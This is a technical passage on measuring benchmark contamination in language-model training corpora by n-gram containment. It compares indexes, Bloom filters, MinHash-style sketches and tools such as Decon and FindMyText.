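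A benchmark of 1,000 items with 50 tokens each has 38 n-grams per item at n = 13, or 38,000 in total. If the corpus has a trillion (10¹²) tokens, or roughly 4 TB of English text, and about as many distinct n-grams, the options compare roughly as follows.

| What one stores | Storage | Work for each new benchmark | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's n-grams, in an inverted index | about 1 MB | reading the whole corpus | practically none |
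| The corpus, in a suffix array | 7 TB | 38,000 lookups, about 13 minutes | none |
| The corpus, in an FM-index | about 2 TB | 38,000 lookups, several hours | none |
| The corpus's n-grams, in a Bloom filter | 1.2 TB of memory | 38,000 lookups, about a second | 1% of absent n-grams seem present |
| One in 100 of the corpus's n-grams, in a sketch | 80 GB | about 380 lookups | sampling error, and no usable result for a single item |

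### Indexing the benchmark

Since the benchmark is tiny compared with the corpus, the simplest method is to index the benchmark and read the corpus past it.

1. Normalize each item, cut it into n-grams, and hash each n-gram. Hashing turns a text into a number of fixed length, and the same text always gives the same number.
2. Build an inverted index, a table that maps each hash to the items containing that n-gram.
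3. Read the corpus one document at a time, normalize it in the same way, and look up the hash of every n-gram.
4. For single-document containment, count how many distinct n-grams of each item the current document contains. At the end of the document, divide by the item's total, keep the result if it is the highest so far, and start again from zero.
5. For corpus-wide containment, mark each benchmark n-gram the first time it turns up. After the last document, divide the number of marked n-grams in each item by the item's total.

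The index needs 8 bytes for each hash and a few more for the item's number, so about 1 MB is enough for the example. Indexes for a hundred such benchmarks would fit in a laptop's memory. Most of the time goes to reading the corpus, which takes 10¹² lookups. A processor core doing ten million lookups a second would need about 28 hours, and 128 cores would need 13 minutes if the disks could supply the data fast enough. The work is easy to divide among machines because each document can be checked separately.

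A larger n need not make hashing slower. Broder used Rabin fingerprints, a kind of hash that can be updated as the window slides along the text, so hashing each new n-gram takes the same time whether it has 8 tokens or 13.

NVIDIA's *Downstream Task Decontamination/Deduplication*, a guide to the company's data-preparation software, describes separate programs for each step of this method. The first writes the benchmark n-grams to a file, which developers can reuse for other corpora. The next counts how often each n-gram occurs in a corpus. These counts are enough to compute corpus-wide containment, but single-document containment would need an extra step because they don't record which n-grams occurred in the same document. The last program removes the matches from the training text, except for n-grams that occur too often.

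Decon, the Olmo team's matching tool, also indexes the benchmark. The Allen Institute for AI's *Fast contamination detection for ML training data*, which describes a version of Decon for Python programmers, shows a sample configuration with 5-token n-grams and a contamination score threshold of 0.8. Decon's lookups don't overlap, so it needs about a fifth as many as step 3.

Indexing the benchmark is probably the best choice for a developer who has to process the whole corpus anyway. But every new benchmark, and every change to n or to the normalization, requires another pass over the corpus.

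### How long the hashes must be

Two different n-grams can have the same hash. Such a collision makes an n-gram that is absent from the corpus look present. Whether this matters depends on the hash length.

A hash of b bits has 2ᵇ possible values. If the corpus has N distinct n-grams, an absent n-gram collides with at least one of them with probability

1 − e^(−N/2ᵇ)

provided the hash function spreads n-grams evenly. With N = 10¹² this gives:

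| Hash length | Possible values | Chance that an absent n-gram seems present |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 4.3 × 10⁹ | practically 100% |
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 60% |
| 48 bits | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 0.4% |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.000005% |

With 32-bit hashes, there are about 233 corpus n-grams for every possible hash value. Practically every value is taken, so every benchmark item would have a measured corpus-wide containment of 1. With 64-bit hashes, a benchmark n-gram that is not in the corpus has about a 1 in 18 million chance of a false match, so the expected number of false matches among all 38,000 benchmark n-grams is 0.002.

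Even with 64-bit hashes, some different n-grams share a hash. A set of 10¹² distinct n-grams has about 5 × 10²³ pairs, and about 27,000 of them collide. These collisions lower the count of distinct n-grams by only about three in a hundred million, too small a change to show in a containment figure.

Much shorter hashes are enough for measuring containment in a single document. With 32 bits, a document of 1,000 n-grams has on average 0.009 false matches with the whole benchmark, so false matches are spread across the corpus and rarely add up within one document. Broder used 40-bit hashes for web pages with about 1,000 shingles each, which was ample for comparing two pages but would be far too short for a comparison with a trillion n-grams.

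### Indexing the corpus with a suffix array

People who want to check many benchmarks against the same corpus can index the corpus instead. One way is to store a table of all its n-grams with their counts, but this requires fixing n in advance and takes a lot of space. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, estimate that a 5-gram table for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would take 28 TB. They used a suffix array, because a single one works for any n.

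A suffix is the part of a text from some position to the end. A suffix array lists the starting positions of all suffixes, sorted by the alphabetical order of the suffixes. The table below shows this order for the text "banana". The column of positions is the suffix array, and the FM-index will use the last column.

| Row | Suffix | Starting position | Letter before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (end of text) | 7 | a |
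| 2 | a | 6 | n |
| 3 | ana | 4 | n |
| 4 | anana | 2 | b |
| 5 | banana | 1 | (none) |
| 6 | na | 5 | a |
| 7 | nana | 3 | a |

Every occurrence of a string is the start of a suffix, and alphabetical order puts the suffixes that start with the same string next to each other. The string "ana" starts the suffixes in rows 3 and 4, so it occurs twice, at positions 4 and 2. Binary search finds such a block by checking the middle entry, deciding which half the string must be in, and repeating on that half. With a trillion entries, finding the first row of the block takes about 40 steps, and finding the last takes another 40. The number of rows in the block is the string's count.

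Liu and colleagues build a suffix array over tokens rather than letters. Each token takes 2 bytes and its entry in the suffix array takes 5, for a total of 7. For RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the index took up about 10 TB of disk space and took two days to build on one machine with 128 processors. Two bytes can represent only 65,536 different tokens, so the larger vocabularies of many newer models would need a third byte, bringing the total to 8 bytes per token.

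Counting an n-gram in RedPajama takes just under 20 milliseconds on average, and the time is nearly the same for n-grams of 2 tokens and 1,000 tokens. At that speed, running the example's 38,000 lookups one after another takes about 13 minutes. The index stays on disk, so the machine answering queries needs little memory.

Building the index needs memory because sorting requires constant jumps around the text. Liu and colleagues therefore split large corpora into parts, index each part separately, and add up the counts. A developer who discards a tenth of an indexed corpus can find which n-grams remain by indexing only the discarded tenth and subtracting its counts from the original counts.

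A suffix array gives both the number and the positions of an n-gram's matches. With a list of where each document starts, one can use these positions to find which documents contain the n-gram. To compute single-document containment, one does this for each of an item's n-grams and counts how many of them each document contains. This is quick for rare n-grams and slow for those with millions of occurrences.

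### Compressing the index

Disk space becomes a problem for larger corpora. According to Xu and colleagues, a suffix array and its text take up six times as much space as the corpus, and a suffix automaton, a related structure, takes up 29 times as much. The first figure seems to be for an index over single bytes, where each byte of text needs a 5-byte entry. Liu and colleagues indexed 5 trillion tokens at 7 bytes each, for a total of 35 TB. That is about three times the size of the text, which Xu and colleagues count as 12 TB.

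Infini-gram mini, the search engine that Xu and colleagues built, uses an FM-index, which biologists have long used to search DNA. The index is 0.44 times the size of the text and can replace it, because one can reconstruct any passage from the index.

The FM-index uses the last column of the "banana" table, which holds the letter before each suffix. A search for "ana" starts with its final letter, "a". The suffixes beginning with "a" are in rows 2 to 4, and the letters before them are n, n and b, so "n" precedes two of them. These are the first and second "n" in the column, and they correspond to the first and second suffixes beginning with "n", in rows 6 and 7. The order is the same because suffixes with the same first letter are sorted by what follows it. The letters before rows 6 and 7 are the second and third "a" in the column, which correspond to the second and third suffixes beginning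 with "a". These are in rows 3 and 4, the same block as before.

This search needs only the column and a quick way to count letters in it, not the text itself. The column compresses to about 0.26 times the size of the original text. Xu and colleagues also keep every 32nd entry of the suffix array and a sparser sample for reconstructing text, which brings the total to 0.44 times the text's size. When a search needs a missing entry, it steps back through the text one letter at a time until it reaches a position whose entry was kept.

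The saving makes much larger corpora searchable. Xu and colleagues indexed about 46 TB of text, including the crawls in which they measured contamination, in 50 days on a single machine. The index takes up 20 TB. Splitting the work among 75 machines would have taken 19 hours. They estimate that all of Common Crawl, the public archive behind most pretraining corpora, comes to about a petabyte and would take 1,200 machine-days to index.

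Searches are slower than with a full suffix array, since each letter of the query adds another step and each step reads from random places on the disk. The average times to count a string were:

| Length of string | The Pile (1.3 TB) | DCLM-baseline (16.7 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bytes | 0.1 s | 0.4 s |
| 50 bytes | 0.4 s | 1.7 s |
| 100 bytes | 0.7 s | 2.9 s |
| 1,000 bytes | 4.8 s | 25.5 s |

Looking up one 50-character string in DCLM-baseline takes 1.7 seconds, so looking up 38,000 of them one at a time would take about 18 hours. This may help explain why Xu and colleagues checked at most 1,000 items per benchmark.

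The compression also limits which kind of containment one can compute. Finding the document for each match is slow, so Xu and colleagues call it impractical to search for documents that contain several given strings. Corpus-wide containment is easy because it needs only the counts. Single-document containment would need the missing positions, so a full suffix array or an index of the benchmark suits it better.

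### Storing the corpus in a Bloom filter

A Bloom filter records only whether an n-gram occurs in the corpus, so it doesn't need to store corpus positions or even whole hashes. It is a long row of bits, all 0 at the start. To add an n-gram, one hashes it with several functions and sets the bit at each resulting position to 1. To look up an n-gram, one checks the bits at its positions. If any bit is 0, the n-gram was never added. If all are 1, it probably was, but other n-grams may have set those bits, so the filter can give false positives but never misses an n-gram that was added.

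A well-designed Bloom filter needs about 1.44 × log₂(1/p) bits per n-gram for a false-positive rate of p, regardless of n-gram length. At p = 0.01 that is 9.6 bits, compared with 64 for storing a full 64-bit hash, and each further tenfold reduction in p adds 4.8 bits. A trillion n-grams at p = 0.01 need 1.2 TB, preferably in memory, because each lookup reads bits scattered across the filter.

To see how false positives affect containment, suppose the true value is c. The lookups find all of the shared n-grams and, by mistake, a fraction p of the remaining 1 − c. On average the measured value is therefore

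c + (1 − c)p

At a false positive rate of p = 0.01, a clean item has an average measured containment of 0.01 instead of 0, and a half-copied item averages 0.505 instead of 0.5. Neither error matters with a contamination threshold of 0.8. An item with 38 shingles needs 31 matches to reach that threshold, and a clean item will practically never get 31 false positives. Only borderline items are at risk. An item with 30 true matches reaches the threshold if at least one of its other eight shingles is a false positive, which has a probability of about 8%.

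False positives matter much more if a single match is enough to flag an item. A clean item with 38 shingles then escapes only if all 38 lookups are correct, so its probability of being wrongly flagged is 1 − (1 − p)³⁸. The storage figures in the table come from *Data Portraits*, in which Marone and Van Durme (2023) built a Bloom filter for the Pile, an open corpus of 825 GiB.

| False-positive rate p | Bits per n-gram | Filter for the Pile | Clean 38-shingle items with a false match |
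|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.6 | 18 GB | 32% |
| 0.001 | 14.4 | 27 GB | 3.7% |
| 0.0001 | 19.2 | 36 GB | 0.4% |

Besides lowering p, one can require two neighboring shingles to match, which reduces the 32% to about 0.4% without extra memory. One can also check the filter's matches against an exact index.

Marone and Van Durme chose a false positive rate of p = 0.001. To check it, they looked up paragraphs from New York Times articles published in August 2023, well after the Pile was assembled, and measured a rate of 0.0007. Some matches were real coincidences that no filter setting can remove, such as the full name of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which fills a 50-character n-gram on its own.

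### Why the filter for the Pile is so small

Marone and Van Durme kept their filter to 27 GB, about 3% of the size of the Pile, by cutting the corpus into non-overlapping blocks of 50 characters and storing only those blocks. Storing the n-gram at every position would take up to fifty times as much space, more than the corpus itself.

One then has to look up every 50-character string in the item, because the positions of the block boundaries in the corpus are unknown. A copied passage of at least 99 characters always contains a whole block, by the same 2n − 1 rule that applies to Decon. But the ordinary containment formula no longer works. A 300-character item has 251 strings of 50 characters, and a complete copy of it in the corpus contains only five or six whole blocks, so its containment is about 0.02 instead of 1.

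Marone and Van Durme correct for this by joining matches that lie exactly 50 characters apart into chains. They divide the length of the longest chain by the length expected if the corpus contained the whole text. Summed over a benchmark, this ratio was 40% for XSum, a set of one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, and about 4% for two sets of Reddit summaries. The Reddit figure is a lower bound, because many of those summaries are too short to be guaranteed to contain a block. Checking about 136,000 texts from these and other test sets took 16.5 seconds, or about 0.1 milliseconds each.

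*Model See, Model Do?* (2026) used the same tool to find out whether code models were trained on the buggy or the corrected version of a piece of code. Its score is the plain fraction of a snippet's n-grams that are in the filter. A single copy of a long file containing the snippet would give a score of about 0.02. Further copies usually add new matches because their block boundaries fall in different places. If the boundaries fall at random, k copies give about 1 − 0.98ᵏ, which is 0.18 for ten copies and 0.51 for 35. This heavy dependence on the number of copies may suit a study of how much exposure a model has had, but the score does not measure containment, and it can be low even when the corpus contains the snippet word for word.

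An advantage of Bloom filters is that a developer could publish one without publishing the corpus, and anyone could then look up a benchmark in it. This doesn't fully protect the corpus, since people can test guesses against the filter. If the filter held the n-gram at every position, someone who knew one passage could reconstruct the text that follows by trying one character at a time. If it held only non-overlapping 50-character blocks, they would have to guess the next 50 characters at once.

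The filter can also hold the benchmark's n-grams instead of the corpus's, but it does not record which item an n-gram came from. The natural measure is then the share of a training document's n-grams that occur anywhere in the benchmark, which reverses the usual direction of containment. Liu and colleagues cleaned the Pile this way with the Big Friendly Filter, a program based on a Bloom filter. They removed a training document if at least 80% of its 13-grams occurred in the Pile's own validation and test sets. The rule removed 0.6% of all documents and 5.3% of those from GitHub, where files are often copied whole. It worked there because those test sets consist of whole documents. A web page of 4,000 shingles that includes a 40-shingle exam question could score as little as 0.01 and would stay in the corpus.

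### Estimating containment from sketches

All the methods so far store either the whole benchmark or the whole corpus in some form. A sketch stores only a sample of a text's hashed n-grams. The sample has to be chosen with care. If we pick 1% of the n-grams of A at random and, separately, 1% of those of B, an n-gram that both texts contain has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in both samples. Even identical texts would then seem to share almost nothing.

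Broder's solution was to let the hash decide. For some whole number m, keep an n-gram if its hash is divisible by m, and call the hashes kept from A L(A). An n-gram has the same hash wherever it occurs, so if both texts contain it, it ends up either in both samples or in neither. On average L(A) has 1/m of the n-grams of A, and the overlap between L(A) and L(B) has 1/m of the shared ones. The factor cancels, so

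|L(A) ∩ L(B)| / |L(A)|

estimates the containment of A in B. If L(A) has k hashes, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is about √(c(1 − c)/k).

For m = 100, the example benchmark of 38,000 n-grams keeps about 380 hashes. At a true containment of 0.1, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/380), or about 0.015, so the estimate will usually fall between 0.07 and 0.13. That is enough to distinguish a heavily copied benchmark from a nearly clean one. But a single item with 38 n-grams keeps only 0.38 hashes on average. About two thirds of the items keep none, and most of the others keep one, which gives a containment estimate of either 0 or 1.

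Broder warned in 1997 that containment estimates for a short document in a much longer one are "rather error prone due to the paucity of samples". To keep sketches small, he suggested doubling m each time a document's length doubles. Two sketches are comparable only at the same m, so the shorter document has to use the longer one's m. A page with 4,000 shingles would have m = 32, at which a 38-shingle question keeps about one hash.

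Sketches therefore work well for containment figures pooled over many items, while exact indexes are better for individual items. Sketches are especially good for comparing entire corpora. If a sketch keeps about one hash in m and m is a million, the sketch of a corpus with 10¹² distinct n-grams holds about a million hashes, which fit in 8 MB. At a containment of 0.1, the standard error of the estimate is 0.0003. Copied n-grams come in long runs, but this does not affect the standard error because the sampling rule accepts or rejects each n-gram separately. Two companies could compare sketches of this size without exchanging any text.

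### Why the usual MinHash sketch is not enough

Deduplication software mostly uses MinHash, a sketch that keeps a fixed number of hashes, such as the 100 smallest. This works for Jaccard similarity but fails for containment when one text is much larger than the other.

Suppose A has 1,000 n-grams, B has a million, and every n-gram in A also occurs in B. If each sketch keeps the 100 smallest hashes, A's sketch covers roughly the lowest tenth of the possible values and B's covers roughly the lowest ten-thousandth. A has on average only 0.1 hashes in that smaller range, so the two sketches will usually have no hashes in common, even though the containment of A in B is 1.

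One can estimate the Jaccard similarity J from the sketches and convert it. With a and b as the numbers of n-grams in A and B, the conversion formula from the first section, rearranged, is

c = J(a + b) / (a(1 + J))

Calculating containment c from Jaccard similarity J requires both set sizes, which the sketches alone do not supply, and magnifies any error in J. In the example, the true J is 0.001, so a sample of 100 contains no match about 90% of the time, which gives c = 0. If the sample contains one match, the estimated J is 0.01 and the estimated c is 9.9.

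Biologists have the same problem when they look for one organism's genome in a sample of soil or gut bacteria, which contains DNA from thousands of species. They usually use FracMinHash, which keeps every hash in the lowest fraction s of the possible values. When s = 1/m, this is in effect Broder's rule.

It has a small bias, which Koslicki, in *Deriving confidence intervals for mutation rates*, works out. If the sketch of A contains at least one hash, the estimate is right on average. If it is empty, the program reports 0. Broder's proof that the estimate is unbiased overlooks the empty case. A text with |A| distinct n-grams has an empty sketch with probability (1 − s)^|A|, so on average the estimate is

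c × (1 − (1 − s)^|A|)

and dividing by the factor in the outer brackets removes the bias. For the whole benchmark at s = 0.01 the factor is practically 1. For a 38-shingle item it is 0.32, so a fully copied item gets a corrected score of 3.2 about a third of the time and 0 otherwise. The average is correct, but neither value is any use for judging the item.

The standard error describes the typical error, and guaranteeing a limit on the error with high confidence requires a larger sample. *Estimating similarity and distance using FracMinHash* recommends values of s for different levels of error and confidence. When the smaller set has 10,000 elements and the tolerable error is 7% or less, it recommends keeping every element. Even for an error of 10% at 95% confidence, it recommends keeping 63%.

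Using only a sample of the hashes considerably reduces the computation for large sets. Rodriguez, Rahman Hera and Koslicki (2025), in *Leveraging FracMinHash Containment for Genomic dN/dS*, kept one hash in 500 and compared 85,205 genomes with each other, about 3.6 billion pairs, in under five hours. A developer could use the same method to map overlaps among thousands of training datasets.

Koslicki also estimates the share of tokens changed, e, from the containment, c. Solving c = (1 − e)ⁿ for e gives 1 − c^(1/n), so a containment of 0.25 at n = 13 suggests that about 10% of the tokens have changed. For text, this estimate is reliable only if the whole item is already known to have been copied, because an exact copy of a quarter of it would give about the same containment.

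Another option is to sketch only one of the two texts. *Mash Screen*, a program for finding known genomes in mixed samples, keeps a small sketch of each genome and compares it with every n-gram in the sample. *CMash* does the same and divides the number of sketch hashes found in the sample by the size of the sketch. A fixed-size sketch is sufficient here because the larger side includes all of its n-grams. The procedure is the same as indexing a benchmark, except that the table holds only some of the n-grams. Exam questions are so short that it makes sense to keep all their n-grams, but a few thousand hashes would be enough for a dataset with billions.

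### Searching for containment among millions of sets

LSH Ensemble is a method for finding every set in a large collection that contains most of a given set, without scanning the whole collection for each query. Zhu and colleagues developed it to find matching database tables. It uses MinHash sketches of 256 values each.

1. Sort the sets by size and divide them into groups of equal number, for example 32, so that the sets in each group have similar sizes.
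2. For a query with q elements and a containment threshold t, work out the lowest Jaccard similarity that could reach t in each group. If the largest set in the group has u elements, this is t / (u/q + 1 − t).
3. Cut each sketch into b bands of r values, and retrieve every set that agrees with the query on all the values of at least one band. A set with Jaccard similarity J has a probability of 1 − (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ of being retrieved, and the program picks b and r for each group to suit its cut-off.
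4. Combine the results from all the groups.

Because step 2 uses the largest set, the conversion itself never excludes a set that meets the threshold, but it lets in smaller sets that don't. In a group of sets with 1,000 to 4,000 elements, a 40-element query with a threshold of 0.8 can retrieve a 1,000-element set with a containment of only 0.21. Narrower groups reduce these false matches, and an exact comparison afterwards can remove the rest. The banding in step 3 is also approximate and can miss sets that qualify. Zhu and colleagues searched 262 million sets from web tables in under three seconds per query, using five machines.

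The method is much less suitable for finding exam questions in web pages. For a 40-shingle question and pages of up to 4,000 shingles, a containment of 0.8 corresponds to a Jaccard cut-off of only 0.008. Even the most permissive setting, 256 bands of one value each, has only an 87% chance of retrieving a 4,000-shingle page at that cut-off. It also retrieves 23% of pages that share just four shingles with the question. An inverted index of the benchmark finds all the qualifying pages in one pass and gives the exact containment for each.

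## Telling copied items from chance overlap

An index shows exactly which n-grams of a benchmark item occur in a corpus, but not why they occur. Some come from copies of the item. Others are common phrases, most of which appear in a corpus of trillions of tokens whether or not it contains the item. Singh and colleagues give "to make every square inch of the" as an example from GSM8K. Under the most lenient settings, they could mark up to about 90% of the items in GSM8K and two other mathematics and programming benchmarks as contaminated. Yet the models they tested that were trained on the Pile showed no measurable advantage on the matching items.

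Using longer n-grams removes matches on short phrases, but not on long boilerplate. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* reports a 61-word passage of wedding-design advice that occurs 61,036 times in the training part of C4, a web corpus, and 61 times in the validation part, which developers keep for testing. A 100-word validation text that includes this passage has 88 13-grams, 49 of them inside the passage. Its containment in the training text is therefore at least 49/88, or about 0.56, even if the other 39 words are new.

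Containment also doesn't depend on where the matches are. Suppose a document contains twelve of an item's forty 8-grams. They could form a single passage of 19 words or be twelve separate phrases spread over a long document. Containment is 0.3 either way, the level at which the Beam team removed a training document. Scattered matches become more likely as documents get longer, since a book has many more phrases than a short web page.

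### Giving rare n-grams more weight

Decon, the matching tool used for Olmo 3, gives each n-gram a weight called its inverse document frequency, or IDF. This is usually the logarithm of the number of texts in a collection divided by the number that contain the n-gram. With base-2 logarithms, an n-gram found in half of the texts has a weight of 1, and one found in 1 of 256 texts has a weight of 8. *Olmo 3* defines the overlap between a stretch of training text t and a benchmark item e as

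O = (sum of the IDF weights of the distinct n-grams that t and e share) / (sum of the IDF weights of all distinct n-grams in e)

If all the weights are equal, this is ordinary containment. The base of the logarithm makes no difference, because it cancels out.

If six of an item's ten shingles are common and have a weight of 1 each, and the other four are rare and have a weight of 8 each, the weights add up to 38.

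| Shingles found in the training text | Containment | Weighted overlap |
|---|---|---|
| The six common ones | 0.60 | 6/38 = 0.16 |
| The four rare ones | 0.40 | 32/38 = 0.84 |
| All ten | 1 | 1 |

Weighted overlap is containment multiplied by the average weight of the matching shingles and divided by the average weight of all the item's shingles. A complete copy scores 1 under both measures, so weighting changes only the scores of partial matches. Weighting reverses the order of the two partial matches, and at a threshold of 0.8 only the match on the rare shingles counts.

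This is a drawback when people adapt a word problem, because its rare shingles tend to contain the names and numbers, which people change first. If someone copied the item above and changed only its four rare shingles, the copy would score 0.16, the same as a page of stock phrases.

The weights also depend heavily on which collection the frequencies come from. Decon computes its weights while building the index of benchmark items, so "rare" apparently means rare among benchmark items. This usefully gives a low weight to an instruction repeated in every item of a benchmark, but it also gives a high weight to a phrase that is common on the web and occurs in only one item.

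Counting frequencies in the training corpus would fix this, but it could hide the worst contamination, because a question that hundreds of websites have copied is itself a common phrase in the corpus. The software in NVIDIA's *Downstream Task Decontamination* has this problem. It ignores n-grams that occur more often than a set limit, ten by default, so a benchmark question with eleven exact copies would stay in the training data.

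### How Decon finds and scores a match

Decon takes n-grams from the training text at regular intervals and looks them up in its index of benchmark questions. When one matches, Decon lists all the items that contain it, then moves outward in both directions, one n-gram at a time, checking which of the listed items also contain each new n-gram. An item that doesn't contain it gets a miss, and Decon drops the item at 11 misses. The search ends when no items are left or the document runs out. Decon then computes O for each item from the distinct n-grams it found around the match.

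With n = 5, replacing one word causes five misses. If misses add up across the item, Decon keeps an item with two replaced words that are far apart but drops one with three. *Olmo 3* doesn't state whether a match resets the count. The count may reset, because the corresponding setting for passages limits consecutive misses. Decon would then keep an item with any number of isolated changes, and drop it only if seven or more words in a row were replaced.

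The search requires matching n-grams to be close together, so phrases from opposite ends of a book can't combine to produce a high score. It does not check their order. According to *Olmo 3*, jumbled n-grams could in principle produce a high score, but the team has not seen this in practice.

Some n-grams, probably including "which of the following is", are so common in benchmarks that searching from each occurrence would waste time. Decon doesn't start a search from these "hot" n-grams. It moves ahead one token at a time until it either finds a less common match, where it starts the search, or stops finding matches.

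Decon then adjusts for length, because a short question is easier to match by accident and should need a closer match. The formula in *Olmo 3* multiplies O by a factor that is 1 up to a length of 20 tokens, falls steadily to 0.8 at 50 tokens, and stays there. Taken literally, this lowers the scores of long matches, the opposite of the stated aim. The setting names refer to the decay of a "perfect match", so the factor is probably the overlap that a question needs. A question of 20 tokens would then need a perfect match, one of 35 tokens an overlap of 0.9, and one of 50 or more an overlap of 0.8.

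Only if the question passes this test does Decon look at the answer and the passage. It scores each part separately and combines the scores with these weights:

| Parts of the item | Question | Answer | Passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 1 | | |
| Question and answer | 0.75 | 0.25 | |
| Question and passage | 0.85 | | 0.15 |
| Question, answer and passage | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Decon gives less weight to questions with fewer than 20 distinct n-grams. It multiplies the question's weight by 0.5 + N/40, where N is the number of distinct n-grams, and adds the weight it removes to the item's other parts. For an item with a question and an answer, a question with 10 distinct n-grams has its weight cut from 0.75 to 0.56, and the answer's weight rises to 0.44. Finally, Decon lowers the scores of items that are short overall, unless the score is a perfect 1.

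To count as evidence of copying, an answer has to appear near the matching question. Many pages in a corpus contain "1889", but few have it next to a question about when the Eiffel Tower was built. Decon looks for short answers token by token and scores longer ones by their weighted n-grams. Passages also have to be near the question, though they may have gaps.

Because of the weights, a question copied in full without its answer scores at most 0.75. The sample configuration for Decon's Python version sets the threshold at 0.8, so such a copy would not be flagged. This is consistent with the rule about nearby answers, but it seems to conflict with the statement in *Olmo 3* that a strong match on an informative question is enough.

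The documentation for *Decon*, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, shows a match from a 30 GB web dataset. The benchmark question is about the focal length of a lens with one silvered face, and all 28 of its words appear in order on a web page, among similar physics questions. The right answer is "concave f 10 cm", and the page has "concave f 20 cm" as one of the options, so this match seems to depend mostly on the question. Decon took about three and a half minutes to check 5.2 million documents and flagged 1,851 of them (0.04%), with about four matches each.

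Many of the matches in the Olmo 3 training data were obvious. Some datasets contained the fields of benchmark items word for word, with template text inserted between them, and often included an entire validation or test set. Scoring each field separately helps detect these copies, because the inserted text splits up the item but leaves the question and the answer intact. The team tuned the tool by reading through its matches, and *Olmo 3* reports no error rates.

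Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *IronLLM*, use a similar but simpler score. IronLLM is a language model with 654 million parameters, small enough to run inside robots and cars. The team built an index of 5-grams from benchmark questions and scored each training document that it retrieved as

0.75 × weighted overlap of the question + 0.25 × weighted overlap of the answer

The team kept candidates with a retrieval score above 0.3 and counted an item as contaminated if the combined score reached 0.8 or the answer overlap alone reached 0.5. They settled borderline cases with benchmark-specific rules and manual inspection.

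Under these rules, a perfect match on the question is enough only if the answer overlap is at least 0.2. The separate rule for answers is much more lenient. If the retrieval score is the same as the combined score, an item with a question overlap of 0.25 and an answer overlap of 0.5 gets 0.31. It stays on the list and counts as contaminated, although three quarters of the question, by weight, is missing. The answer rule is reasonable for long worked solutions, which seldom match by accident. Without manual inspection, it would probably cause many false matches for short factual answers.

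### Checking the order and position of matches

Rarity weighting still treats a text as a set, so it can't distinguish a passage from its scattered parts. An experiment by Jiang and colleagues shows how wrong a measure can be when it ignores position. They looked for overlap between training documents and SST-2, a benchmark of sentences from film reviews. A rule based on the share of tokens in matching 6-grams flagged 76% of the documents at a threshold of 70%. Another rule based on the share of matching 5-grams in a sentence flagged only 1.2% at a threshold of 10%.

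These results are inconsistent if the first rule counts a token only where it is part of a match. Matching 6-grams that cover 70% of a document's tokens must include at least 23% of its 5-grams, so the second rule would have flagged nearly all the same documents. More likely, the first rule counted every occurrence of a token that appeared in any match. Jiang and colleagues object to the token-based rule because a token can mean different things in different contexts.

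*FindMyText* (Olsen, Lison and colleagues, 2026) uses position as the main criterion for telling copied text from chance overlap. It looks for matches that appear in the same order and at about the same spacing in both texts. It was designed mainly to find copyrighted text in web corpora.

1. Split the text into words, form all 5-grams, and hash them.
2. Slide a window over the hashes, six at a time, and keep the smallest hash in each window. This is called winnowing, and the hashes that remain are the text's fingerprints.
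3. Store each fingerprint of the corpus in an inverted index, with its document and its position in characters.
4. For a query text, retrieve the documents that share at least a minimum number of fingerprints with it.
5. For each shared fingerprint, subtract its position in the query from its position in the document. The result is the offset.
6. Link two shared fingerprints if their positions in the query are at most 30 characters apart and their offsets differ by at most 30. The score depends on the largest group of linked fingerprints, which Olsen and colleagues call a chain.

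Winnowing keeps the smallest hash in each window. For the hashes 9, 4, 7, 2, 8, 6, 5 and a window of three, the smallest values in successive windows are 4, 2, 2, 2 and 5, so the fingerprints are 4, 2 and 5. With a window of six, winnowing keeps about two hashes in seven. Broder's rule of keeping hashes divisible by m also treats matching passages the same way in both texts, but it can skip a long passage if none of the hashes there is divisible by m. Winnowing always keeps at least one hash per window, so any run of ten words that two texts share gives them a fingerprint in common.

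The offsets show whether the shared fingerprints belong together. Suppose a query shares four fingerprints with each of two documents:

| Position in query | Position in document 1 | Offset | Position in document 2 | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,510 | 1,500 | 4,210 | 4,200 |
| 30 | 1,530 | 1,500 | 330 | 300 |
| 48 | 1,549 | 1,501 | 2,798 | 2,750 |
| 70 | 1,571 | 1,501 | 95 | 25 |

Document 1 has a copy of the passage about 1,500 characters further in, with one extra character in the middle. All four fingerprints form a chain. Document 2 has the same four fingerprints in different places, and no two of them form a chain.

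The program compares the length of the chain with the number of fingerprints that a copied passage should have. A passage of 1,000 characters has about 182 English words and 178 5-grams, which yield about 51 fingerprints. If 5% of the words differ, 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the 5-grams stay intact, and the expected number of fingerprints falls to 39. A chain of exactly the expected length scores 0.5, and longer chains score closer to 1. The limit of 30 characters is only five or six words, so one changed word can split a chain in two.

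Olsen and colleagues tested the program on 381,000 Wikipedia articles, 245,000 scientific papers from the arXiv repository and 171 million web pages. For each corpus they made 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative queries. Each positive query contained about half a page from a document in the corpus, with small edits such as changed capitals and split words, surrounded by unrelated text. They made each negative query from a whole document by repeatedly reordering its parts, having a language model paraphrase sections, or inserting boilerplate, until the query and the original shared no passage longer than one or two sentences.

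The results are AUC values. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Wikipedia | arXiv | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinHash estimate of Jaccard similarity | 0.357 | 0.279 | 0.691 |
| Number of shared fingerprints | 0.748 | 0.364 | 0.831 |
| Fingerprint chains | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

On scientific papers, counting shared fingerprints did worse than guessing. Because the papers are long, a reordered and partly paraphrased paper can still share more fingerprints with the original than a copied half page does. Dividing the raw count by the number of fingerprints in the query would probably not have helped, since the copied half page makes up only part of a positive query, while much of a reordered document still comes from the original.

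Chains do so well partly because the negatives are built to contain no chains. In one negative, the "fifteenth episode of the thirtieth season" of *The Simpsons* has become the "fifteenth installment of the fortieth cycle". A search for copied passages should ignore such a text, but if the original were a benchmark item, an evaluator would call a faithful paraphrase of it contamination. The AUC of 0.999 therefore measures how well the program finds nearly verbatim copies, and the program still misses paraphrases.

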